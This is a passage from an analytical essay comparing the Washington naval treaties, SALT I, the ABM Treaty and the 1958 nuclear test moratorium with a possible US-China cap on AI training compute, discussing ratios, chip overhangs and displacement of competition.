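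Hoffman denies that the treaties held the United States back. He calculates that without them Japan would have had 55 per cent of American strength in capital ships, so the treaty of 1922 hardly changed the balance. Krepon's figures give a similar ratio. If each country had kept everything it scrapped or gave up, the United States would have had about 1.27 million tons and Japan about 716,000, or 56 per cent as much.

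Both calculations assume that the two countries would have finished their ships. Katō Tomosaburō said he had wanted to scrap Japan's plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers because there was no chance of building it. The United States could have afforded its programme, but Congress had rejected a larger one in 1919 and cut the naval budget again in 1920, before the treaty.

A limit does not restrain a country that stays below it. In 1936 the United States was more than 50,000 tons under its ceiling for aircraft carriers, while Japan had reached its own. Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in London in 1930, later wrote that "Congress and the President, supported by the public", rather than the treaty he had negotiated, had prevented the building of warships. He was defending his own work, but the tonnage figures support his claim.

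Costlow's point about expectations still partly holds, since hopes for a future treaty could have kept Congress below the limits of the existing one. But those hopes cannot explain the cuts of 1919 and 1920, and they hardly seem necessary to explain Hoover's cuts during the Depression. The ban on Pacific fortifications is a similar case. It stopped the United States from fortifying Guam and the Philippines, and the naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed it for what it took to win them back. But the United States was free to fortify Hawaii throughout and spent almost nothing on doing so.

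If there had been no treaty and Congress had still refused to build warships, Japan could have gone on adding cruisers and perhaps battleships, and its chance to attack might have come sooner. If the failure of the conference had instead shocked Congress into a naval race, as President Warren Harding threatened, Japan would have fallen so far behind in the 1920s that it might have had no such chance in 1941. Maurer and Maurer think Harding could have got a naval programme through Congress in that case. But Congress's record before and after 1922 suggests that it would more likely have refused to build, in which case the treaties did no harm.

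The timing also counts against the simple version of the charge. Japan's projected fall from 70 to 30 per cent came from American ships that Congress ordered after the limits had ended. If the 5 to 3 ratio had still held, Nagano would have had no such decline to fear. Japan ended up in this position because both sides restrained their shipbuilding for a time, and then the United States, which had about ten times Japan's industry, stopped doing so.

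Oil was another cause of the war. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and in July 1941 it occupied southern Indochina. The United States responded with an embargo that cut off 80 per cent of Japan's oil, and demanded that Japan leave both Indochina and China. Record thinks Japanese aggression was the root cause of the war and that the embargo drove Japan's leaders to conclude that it was better to fight now than later. He judges that war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941. If so, the naval forecasts better explain why Japan attacked that year than why it went to war at all.

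The treaties probably made war a little less likely in the 1920s, when they ended an expensive contest in battleships. They had a small effect on the likelihood of war in 1941, but it is unclear whether they raised or lowered it. The case still shows how freezing the balance of forces could be dangerous. The danger is greatest after the limits end, if one side can build much faster than the other and both sides foresee this.

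### What ratio would the United States and China fix?

Warship tonnage was a fairly clear measure, though Japan understated the weight of some cruisers by up to 3,000 tons and two American carriers exceeded the limit by the same amount. AI has no equally good measure. Negotiators could count chips, limit the compute used in each training run or compare the finished models, and each method would give a very different balance between the rival states.

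The United States is far ahead in chips, measured by where the chips are. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The Chinese share includes chips made in China.

The gap is wider when measured by ownership. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while five American companies owned about 71 per cent, roughly fourteen times as much. But this estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which may account for a third of China's total. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (Analysts use the H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022,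 as a common measure.) Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes these. To agree on a ratio, China might have to declare chips that it was never supposed to have, and the two sides would have to decide which country's total should include the chips a Chinese company rents in Malaysia.

The best models are much closer than the chips. Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, with a smallest gap of four months and a largest of fourteen. More recent estimates vary:

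- From January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. This is only a rough guide to China's position, but in July the best open-weight model was Chinese, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, as an expert says in Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, and a gap in scores is hard to compare with a gap in months.
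- In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers.

Chinese laboratories are less than a year behind American ones, with perhaps a seventh of the compute. A ratio in chips would therefore be a poor guide to whose models were better, and a ratio in model quality would need a measure that both governments trusted.

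Neither obvious ratio looks easy to agree on. A limit of 7 to 1 in chips would give China about 14 per cent of the American total, and Japanese admirals were furious at being limited to 60 per cent. Beijing would probably find an equal cap on each training run easier to accept, but the United States would give up more than China because it has more chips to train with. Japan demanded a similar common upper limit in 1935, and the stronger naval powers refused for roughly the same reason.

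Any ratio the two sides fixed would probably go out of date quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s in 2026, and Nvidia to produce 23 million. If Huawei has to rely on memory chips made in China, its output could be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. China's real share would then shrink while its agreed share stayed the same. Like Japan under the naval treaty, it would be protected by a ratio it could not maintain in an open race.

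American policy could also shift the balance in China's favor. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. China would then have outgrown its share and would want a larger one.

Even the unit used to measure the ratio could go out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by one measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Two countries with equal compute on paper could therefore run quite different numbers of agents. Battleship tonnage also became a worse measure of naval power, although more slowly. The 1922 treaty counted battleships most carefully, but by December 1941 they were targets for aircraft from carriers, a type so new in 1922 that the treaty classed the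 existing ones as experimental.

### Chips that pile up under a cap

A compute cap would limit training runs but not the number of chips. If companies keep buying chips, a gap opens between the largest run the agreement allows and the largest one they could carry out. People in AI policy call this gap an overhang. The 1922 treaty left no comparable reserve of finished battleships, because it stopped navies from building them.

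The data centre in the earlier example, with its 100,000 chips, could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Suppose that two countries cap runs at this size for three years, and that the centre's stock of chips doubles every year. When the cap expires, the centre has eight times as many chips. Its owner could then start a 100-day run of about 2.8 × 10^27 operations, or repeat the largest permitted run in twelve and a half days. Without the cap, the largest run would have doubled each year instead of growing eightfold at once.

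Doubling every year is slow by current standards. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and if this continued, the total stock would eventually grow at about the same rate.

| Yearly growth of the stock | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 4 | 8 |
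| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 times | 3 | 9 | 27 |

Growth shows some signs of slowing, but Epoch AI finds that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. If better algorithms also doubled each year what a given amount of compute could achieve, the eightfold increase would be equivalent to a 64-fold one.

The main reason to worry is how quickly a rival could act once a compute cap expired. Japan began designing its giant Yamato-class battleships in 1934 and laid down the first in 1937, so its rivals had years to react, even if they used them badly. But a laboratory with its chips already installed could start a much larger run within days of the cap's expiry and have the result within months. Each government would know that the other could do this, so both would be tempted to prepare a run in advance, and perhaps to start it a little before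 the cap expired.

The jump would also be unequal. In an invented case, the United States starts with seven units of compute and China with one, under an equal cap on training runs. Each year the American stock doubles and the Chinese stock grows by half. After three years the United States has 56 units and China about 3.4, so the ratio has gone from 7 to 1 to nearly 17 to 1, though the cap could have kept their best models similar in capability throughout. Chinese leaders might then see the expiry date much as Nagano saw the second half of 1942. They would be less likely than Japan to act on that view, since China has nuclear weapons and Fearon doubts that even very capable AI would overcome them. But that view would make a crisis over Taiwan in the last year of the cap more dangerous.

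The main argument against this worry is that, without a cap, the two countries would have bought the same chips, or more, and would already have trained the larger models. So after three years the cap would normally leave AI no more capable than it would otherwise have been, though it might if laboratories that could not train larger models put the money into algorithms and made faster progress there. Without a cap, China would also have faced the American lead from the start, rather than all at once when the cap ended. The delay could be worth a faster rise in capability afterwards if the two governments used the extra three years to learn how to control the models or to agree on a longer cap.

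Companies might also buy fewer chips, since a laboratory that cannot train a larger model has one less reason to expand. But it would still need chips to run its models for customers, and demand for AI chips currently exceeds supply. Chips that accumulated under a cap would therefore rarely sit idle. Much of the world's AI compute today is also held outside the leading laboratories. To use all these chips for a single training run, a company would have to take them away from paying customers, and a government might have to take them from several companies. A government could do this in a crisis, but it would take time and others would notice.

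Eight times as many chips also do not make possible a training run eight times as large. The chips may be spread over many sites. Even within one site, chips spend more time waiting for data from each other as their number grows, and engineers who had been barred from trying anything larger for three years would probably run into failures that they would otherwise have solved gradually. These problems might delay the jump by months but would not prevent it, and they would favour the side with the largest single data centres. That is currently the United States. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

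An overhang is therefore a serious objection to a cap that ends on a fixed date if nobody limits chips and one side adds them much faster than the other. It is a weaker objection to a cap that rises in steps or comes with limits on chips.

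## Competition that moves to what is not limited: SALT I

When an agreement stops rivals from building one kind of weapon, they often put the money and engineers into another, as navies did with heavy cruisers in the 1920s. This shift can make both sides safer if the new forces are cheaper, or if they survive an attack well but are of little use for starting one. It can also be merely wasteful if both sides spend heavily and the balance between them hardly changes. It becomes dangerous when the new weapons give an advantage to whoever attacks first, which is the problem Fearon's gunslingers face.

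Critics of partial agreements often cite SALT I, the first agreements to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. The two countries froze the number of their missile launchers and then put several warheads on each missile. By the late 1970s many Americans feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy their land-based missiles.

### The launcher freeze

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years, while the two sides negotiated a fuller treaty. Neither side could start building new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and each accepted a ceiling on its submarine launch tubes.

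| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes in 1972, including those under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine launch tubes | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The agreement does not state silo totals. The figures here come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and other accounts differ by a few silos.

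A side could exceed its starting number of submarine missile tubes only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers, either in silos or on old submarines. The Soviet Union could replace 210 launchers this way and the United States 54. Where submarines replaced silos, the agreement itself moved forces in a safer direction, because a submarine at sea is harder to find than a fixed silo.

The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads a missile could carry, and it explicitly allowed both sides to modernise their missiles. The American negotiators accepted fewer launchers because the United States had more warheads and more accurate missiles, according to *SALT II*, an official history by the U.S. Department of Defense.

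Even the limits on missile size left room for growth. The two delegations agreed not to increase silo dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent. The United States also wanted to define any missile above 79 cubic metres as heavy, but the Soviet side refused to agree on a definition. In 1974 the Soviet Union began replacing one of its light missiles, the SS-11, with the SS-19. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) objected that the new missile was more than 60 per cent larger by volume. Increasing a silo's width and depth by 15 per cent raises its volume by about half, so the silo limit did little to prevent the deployment of a much larger missile.

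### Many warheads on one missile

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, is one of several warheads that a single missile sends to different targets. President Lyndon Johnson authorised the American programme in January 1965, partly to overwhelm expected Soviet missile defences. MIRVs were also a cheap way to add firepower because they needed no new silos. The United States first flight-tested them in August 1968 and finished testing in the summer of 1970 (Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). The Soviet Union began testing only in 1973 but was deploying MIRVs by 1974.

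The Pentagon's annual reports from those years give these totals for strategic warheads:

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Mid-1972, just after the signing | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 |
| September 1977, just before the freeze expired | 8,400 | 3,300 |
| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

By 1990 the two countries together had added more than 13,000 strategic warheads since signing SALT I.

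### The silo arithmetic

The danger came more from the number of warheads on each missile than from the total. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which has a 4 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of happening, so about 40 of the 1,000 silos would survive.

Destroying 960 missiles takes 2,000 warheads. If each of the attacker's missiles carries one warhead, it has to fire 2,000 missiles, and so uses up its own missiles faster than it destroys its enemy's. If each carries ten, it has to fire only 200.

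Now suppose that each side has exactly 1,000 missiles. With single warheads, the attacker can aim only one at each silo.

| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 200 |
| Silos destroyed | 800 | 960 |
| Attacker's remaining missiles | 0 | 800 |
| Defender's remaining missiles | 200 | 40 |
| Attacker's remaining warheads | 0 | 8,000 |
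| Defender's remaining warheads | 200 | 400 |

Attacking first is foolish when each missile carries one warhead, but when each carries ten, whichever side attacks first ends up with twenty times as many warheads as the other. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to two presidents, called MIRVs in silos a "good killer, but not a good survivor". In a crisis, each government would know that the other could gain by attacking first, and might fear waiting more than war.

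The example is simplified in ways that favour the attacker. It treats each warhead's success as independent, but one fault in a guidance system could affect all missiles of that type. The explosion of the first warhead could also throw the second off course or destroy it. The 80 per cent figure depends on accuracy. If each warhead had only a 40 per cent chance, two per silo would leave 360 silos standing, and the attacker would need about seven per silo to do as well as before. The example also leaves out bombers and submarines.

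### The window of vulnerability

The Department of Defense history estimates that a couple of hundred large, accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, in a surprise attack. James Schlesinger, Defense Secretary from 1973 to 1975, thought this threat would gradually undermine deterrence. The United States would still have its submarines, but their warheads were too small and inaccurate to destroy silos. A president could then retaliate only against Soviet cities, and the remaining Soviet missiles could destroy American cities in return.

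Others in Washington were less worried. Analysts on the National Security Council staff thought the submarines would deter an attack even if Minuteman became vulnerable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff judged in 1972 that a successful strike would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the Air Force thought the danger was grossly exaggerated.

The fear grew anyway, and people began to speak of a "window of vulnerability". In some intelligence projections, the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 warheads on its ICBMs alone by the mid-1980s. In the mid-1970s a panel of outside experts called Team B reviewed the CIA's work and assumed the worst about Soviet accuracy. According to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*, this skewed the CIA's later estimates, and panel members who took senior posts under President Ronald Reagan pushed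 for an American build-up.

Soviet archives later proved the fear wrong. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t*, found that American analysts had greatly overestimated how accurate Soviet missiles were and how well their silos could withstand an attack. The Soviet Union could not have carried out a successful first strike, and it probably never sought the means for one. Its missiles were still too inaccurate for such a strike in 1991. American accuracy improved faster, so the silo arithmetic may have described the danger to the Soviet Union better than the danger to the United States.

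MIRVs therefore did more to raise fear than to give Moscow a real chance of winning. But false fears can also lead to war, and Podvig counts this one among the main reasons relations between the two countries deteriorated so badly in the late 1970s.

### Why SALT II did not close the gap

Both governments already had MIRVs by the time they tried to limit them. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed in Vladivostok to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs. If each of those missiles carried ten warheads, each side could have 13,200, far more than an attack on 1,000 silos requires.

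President Jimmy Carter proposed much deeper cuts in March 1977. The Soviet leaders rejected them, partly because Carter had announced them publicly and discarded the work done at Vladivostok, as Matthew Oyos recounts in an article on Carter's arms control policy. The SALT II treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979 stayed close to the Vladivostok terms, but also limited the number of warheads on each type of missile and allowed each side only one new type of ICBM.

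Much of the delay came from disputes over weapons outside the original categories. The Soviet Union had a new bomber, the Backfire, which some Americans thought could reach the United States. The Americans had long-range cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that fly low and strike accurately. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States did not ratify SALT II. Both governments said they would observe it anyway, but according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, the United States gave up that commitment in 1986.

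### How far the freeze was to blame

MIRVs were not a response to the launcher freeze, since President Johnson approved them more than seven years before it and the United States finished testing them almost two years before it. The number of American warheads grew by about 1,100 a year in the eighteen months before the signing and by about 930 a year in the three years after. If the freeze had moved American engineers from launchers to warheads, that growth should have sped up.

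The key decision on MIRVs came in 1969 and 1970, when a ban might still have worked. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but once a side had fully tested MIRVs, nobody could tell from a distance which missiles carried them. In 1969 Gerard Smith, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, proposed that both countries stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences. His agency calculated that the Soviet Union could have eight warheads on each of its largest missiles by 1978, or 3,200 on 400 missiles. Smith warned Nixon and his advisers that by leaving some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

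Nixon forbade him to make the proposal. To satisfy Congress, the White House did offer a ban in April 1970, but added on-site inspections, which it knew Moscow would refuse. Both the American offer and the Soviet counter-offer prohibited deployment, but the American one also prohibited testing and allowed production, while the Soviet one prohibited production and allowed testing. Each offer would have let the side proposing it continue the work it most needed. Michael Krepon writes in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that the American conditions also included inspecting Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and dismantling early-warning radars.

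Moscow might have refused a serious offer too. Krepon thinks hard-liners in both capitals considered MIRVs necessary. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), he explains the American decision mainly by the growth of Soviet forces and the American wish to be able to destroy them. The Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird later wrote that MIRVs were the only feasible answer because many members of Congress were hostile to military spending. These reasons for choosing MIRVs did not depend on an agreement.

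The freeze may still have made matters worse in some ways. John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, warned in June 1970 that if negotiators separated MIRVs from the rest of the package, they would probably be unable to ban them later. He turned out to be right. In May 1973 Kissinger asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own, and Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

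Nixon's officials also promised new weapons to win support for the agreement. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) describes how they pressed ahead with a new ICBM, a new submarine missile and the B-1 bomber, partly to reassure conservatives and the Pentagon. They might have wanted these weapons anyway, but the weapons also became part of what they gave the Pentagon in return for approving the agreement.

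A more technical problem was that the freeze fixed the number of silos an attacker had to hit while the number of warheads grew. Without the freeze, a side that feared for its 1,000 silos could have built another 1,000, and at two warheads per silo the attacker would have needed 4,000 warheads instead of 2,000. That side could also have put missiles on trucks or trains, but the American delegation discouraged this by declaring in 1972 that it would consider mobile land-based missiles inconsistent with the aims of the agreement. The United States had chosen in the 1960s to stop adding ICBMs, and Congress would probably not have paid for another thousand silos. So for the five years of the freeze, the agreement seems to have ruled out a remedy that the United States was unlikely to use.

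The cap on Soviet launchers has to be weighed against these harms. At a rate of 200 to 300 a year, the Soviet Union would have added 1,000 to 1,500 missiles in five years, and many could have carried MIRVs. It is unclear whether Moscow would have kept up that rate, and the Heritage Foundation argued that the agreement merely legitimised a build-up already under way. But without SALT I, the two sides would most likely have raced in both launchers and warheads. Compared with that, the agreement probably did not raise the risk of war, though it lowered the risk much less than a ban on MIRVs would have.

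### Displacement as a strategy

Some of Nixon's officials wanted the competition to shift. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the agreement "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where the United States had a significant advantage. Cameron and Maurer both describe this as a way to limit Soviet numbers while the United States competed in what it did best. The political scientist Brendan Green makes a similar argument in a book reviewed in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack* (Perkovich, 2021).

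The United States kept its lead in warheads for the term of the agreement, as Kissinger had assured the senators it would, but the advantage did not last as he had hoped. The Soviet Union had larger missiles, which could eventually carry more warheads each. By the spring of 1973 Kissinger was warning Nixon that unlimited MIRVs could put the United States at a disadvantage. He told Alexis Johnson, the new chief negotiator, that even equal numbers would not help, because "that just makes it a first strike world again".

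In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Krepon doubts that he had overlooked the implications. Kissinger had described the future danger to American ICBMs in a memo to Nixon in July 1970. Kissinger's aide William Hyland later called the refusal to ban MIRVs a fateful decision that harmed American security. But Hyland doubted that Nixon could have made the Pentagon accept both a MIRV ban and tight limits on missile defences.

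Cameron defends the strategy. American allies in Europe relied on the United States to use nuclear weapons on their behalf, and when the Soviet Union caught up in numbers, they began to doubt that it would. An American lead in technology helped reassure them, which gave countries such as West Germany less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. On this view, some of the weapons that made the balance between the superpowers less stable also helped prevent other dangers. Perkovich doubts that the nuclear balance had much political effect. He points out that it made almost no difference to the Vietnam War, the 1973 Middle East war or the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

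### The competition that the ABM Treaty did close

The ABM Treaty worked better than the launcher freeze. It allowed each side to defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. The two governments later reduced this to one site each. Nixon had planned twelve. The Soviet Union wanted to limit defences first, but Nixon and Kissinger refused to limit them without some limit on Soviet missiles. In May 1971 the two sides settled on a separate treaty for defences and a looser agreement on offensive weapons.

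Defences and MIRVs would have been especially dangerous together. A few hundred interceptors could not stop thousands of warheads in a full attack, but they might stop most of a weak retaliation. In the example above, the defender has 400 warheads left after the attack, so an attacker that also had several hundred interceptors around its country might hope to escape serious harm. By keeping defences small, the treaty made a first strike with MIRVs less attractive.

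The ABM Treaty also closed off the obvious ways around its limits. It banned testing and deploying new kinds of missile defence, limited the power of certain radars and restricted how each side could test its anti-aircraft missiles, as Maurer explains in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. It still allowed laboratory research. Perkovich credits the treaty, along with later limits on missiles, with preventing an even more wasteful race and stabilising the competition for thirty years. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

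The ABM Treaty did not stop MIRVs, although missile defences had been one of the main reasons for building them. Officials in 1969 had expected that a ban on defences would lead almost automatically to a ban on MIRVs. But the Pentagon also wanted MIRVs as a cheap way to counter the growing number of Soviet missiles, and the treaty did not remove that reason.

### What a compute cap would leave free

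Like the launcher freeze, a compute cap would limit something that outsiders can measure fairly well but leave unrestricted much of what determines its effect. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI to keep improving even under a cap below the compute that developers commonly use, because they could still improve their data and algorithms. They could also use more compute to run finished models, and governments could put those models into more weapons and command systems.

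Suppose algorithms become three times more efficient each year, so that a developer needs a third as much compute as the year before to get the same result. After two years, a training run capped at 10^26 operations would achieve what 9 × 10^26 operations did when the cap began. After three years, it would achieve what 2.7 × 10^27 did.

Threefold a year is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI researchers, who found that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months gives an eightfold gain in efficiency after two years. The gain would be about 28-fold at five months and 3-fold at fourteen. The rate may have changed since, and negotiators would have to choose a cap without knowing the rate well.

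Most of this progress would happen without a cap too, so only the additional progress counts as displacement. Suppose that without a cap the largest training runs would grow 2.5-fold a year, roughly as fast as sales of AI computing power have grown. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the combined gain would be 7.5-fold a year, or about 56-fold in two years, compared with 9-fold under the cap. If the cap led more researchers to work on algorithms and raised algorithmic progress to fourfold a year, the two-year gain would be 16-fold, still far below 56. Algorithms would have to improve 7.5-fold every year to cancel the cap's effect. The cap would also slow algorithmic progress somewhat, because some methods show their benefits only in training runs larger than it allows.

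Laboratories could also get around the cap by generating training data. A laboratory can use an existing model to write millions of solved problems, check the answers and train the next model on the best ones. Generating and checking the problems takes a great deal of compute but is not training in the ordinary sense, so whether it counts toward the cap would depend on the wording. A cap that left it out would have the same weakness as the 1972 rule that limited silos more tightly than the missiles inside them.

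The compute used to run models would probably matter most. A finished model often does better on a hard problem if it can reason for longer or make many attempts, and a country with more chips can run more copies at once. According to earlier figures from Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the world could run 21 times as many agents after two years, even if nobody trained a better model.

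The United States and China could each expect this shift to favour them. The United States has about seven times as many chips as China, and an equal cap on training runs would leave it free to use them to run models. China's models are less than a year behind in quality, so it might prefer to compete on algorithms rather than on the size of training runs. In 1972 Kissinger similarly bet that competition outside the limits would favour the United States, but the Soviet Union had MIRVs two years later.

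### Which shifts would reward a first strike

Most of the displaced effort would probably be harmless or wasteful. If companies respond to a cap by making models cheaper to run, or by training them on better medical or programming data, neither country gains much from attacking the other. Two armies that both use AI to plan supplies might spend a great deal without either gaining an advantage.

Better algorithms are more worrying if they stay secret. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not a new training method, just as it could photograph a silo but not measure a missile's accuracy. American analysts in the 1970s overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and feared an attack that the Soviet Union could not have carried out. Under a compute cap, the United States and China might similarly overestimate each other's hidden progress. Testing each other's released models would help,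 but it would not cover models that a government kept for its own use.

The closest equivalent to MIRVs would be AI that helped one side find the other's submarines and mobile missile launchers. In the 1970s, American submarines could retaliate even if the silos were destroyed. If AI could reliably find submarines and mobile launchers, much more of the force would be as vulnerable to a first strike as the silos were.

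Even then, a first strike would be risky. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and AI gives its rival an 80 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. On average two submarines would survive, and the chance of sinking all ten would be only about 11 per cent. American missile submarines in 1972 had sixteen launch tubes each, so two could fire 32 missiles, or 320 warheads if each missile carried ten. Fear for its submarines could still make a government quicker to launch, as Rendall and colleagues warn.

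Run-time compute could also make surprise attacks more attractive. A country could run thousands of copies of a model to search for flaws in a rival's military networks and keep the flaws secret until a war. Such flaws lose their value once the rival repairs them, so an attacker would have reason to use them early. A country could also use the same chips to find and fix flaws in its own networks, which would make both sides safer if both did it. But neither could easily tell whether the other was preparing an attack or repairing its own networks.

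Armed forces will pursue some of these uses with or without a compute cap. A cap could even slow them down by leaving them with weaker models. It would do harm if it led governments to move people and chips into the most dangerous uses faster than they otherwise would. The September dialogue does not restrict such uses. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, would not prevent them either, since a human could still order an attack that was tempting only because AI had found the submarines.

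## Hidden racing and sudden breakout: test moratoria and the ban on biological weapons

A navy that switches from battleships to heavy cruisers does so in plain view and within the rules. A state can also work in secret on the very thing it has promised to limit, or get ready to resume that work as soon as it is free to. People often call all of this cheating, but it helps to separate three kinds of conduct:

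- In legal preparation, a state keeps the means to leave an agreement quickly, for example by maintaining a test site. Few agreements forbid this.
- In a secret breach, it does what the agreement forbids and hides it.
- In an open exit, it announces that it is leaving, with or without much notice.

Inspectors can catch a breach, but they may have no right to object to preparation. A state that leaves an agreement may do little harm if it gives long notice. Japan gave two years' notice before it left the naval treaties, and its rivals could have used that time to build. Breakout is most dangerous when a state prepares secretly and then leaves with almost no notice.

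States hide weapons work even without an agreement, but an agreement can make the secrecy more dangerous because the other side has stopped advancing. A small hidden programme that would fall far behind in an open race can overtake a rival that keeps its word.

### The test moratorium of 1958

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and fear of the fallout spread around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the attempts to stop testing through declassified documents at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent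 of underground tests down to five kilotons. (The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.) They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide whether inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

The day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain also stopped. The year would start on 31 October, when negotiations on a permanent ban would begin. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to the date for the talks but not to a moratorium, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), a history published by the US Energy Department. The moratorium therefore had no signed text and no agreed inspections.

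The 1958 test moratorium nearly failed in its first week because the Soviet Union went on testing until 3 November. Eisenhower declared in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that this released the United States from its offer to suspend tests, but that it would hold off "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped testing too.

The talks in Geneva stalled over inspection. New American data suggested, wrongly as it turned out, that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. Critics also worked out ways to evade a ban, such as muffling a bomb by exploding it in a huge underground cavity. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), released on 29 December, announced that the moratorium would end two days later. The United States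 considered itself free to test again, but would announce publicly that it was resuming tests before it did so. Meanwhile its laboratories would continue weapons research and small experiments.

Some of those experiments came close to breaking the moratorium. In 1960 and 1961, the Los Alamos laboratory carried out 35 experiments in which nuclear material briefly began to fission but released only a tiny amount of energy. Two of its scientists, Robert Thorn and Donald Westervelt, described them publicly in 1987.

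The Pentagon was also preparing to resume testing. In *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy reported that he had ordered preparations for a limited test series from February 1960 and a larger one by the middle of that year. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Soviet diplomats complained that one NATO country was testing while the others negotiated.

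### Forty-five tests in 65 days

At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb on 1 September. In his foreword to Ogle's history, John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, counts 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. The largest, on 30 October, remains the most powerful bomb ever exploded. *An unearthly spectacle* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2021) puts its yield at 50 megatons, half of what its designers had planned for and more than 3,300 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Foster gives 63 megatons, which is probably too high.

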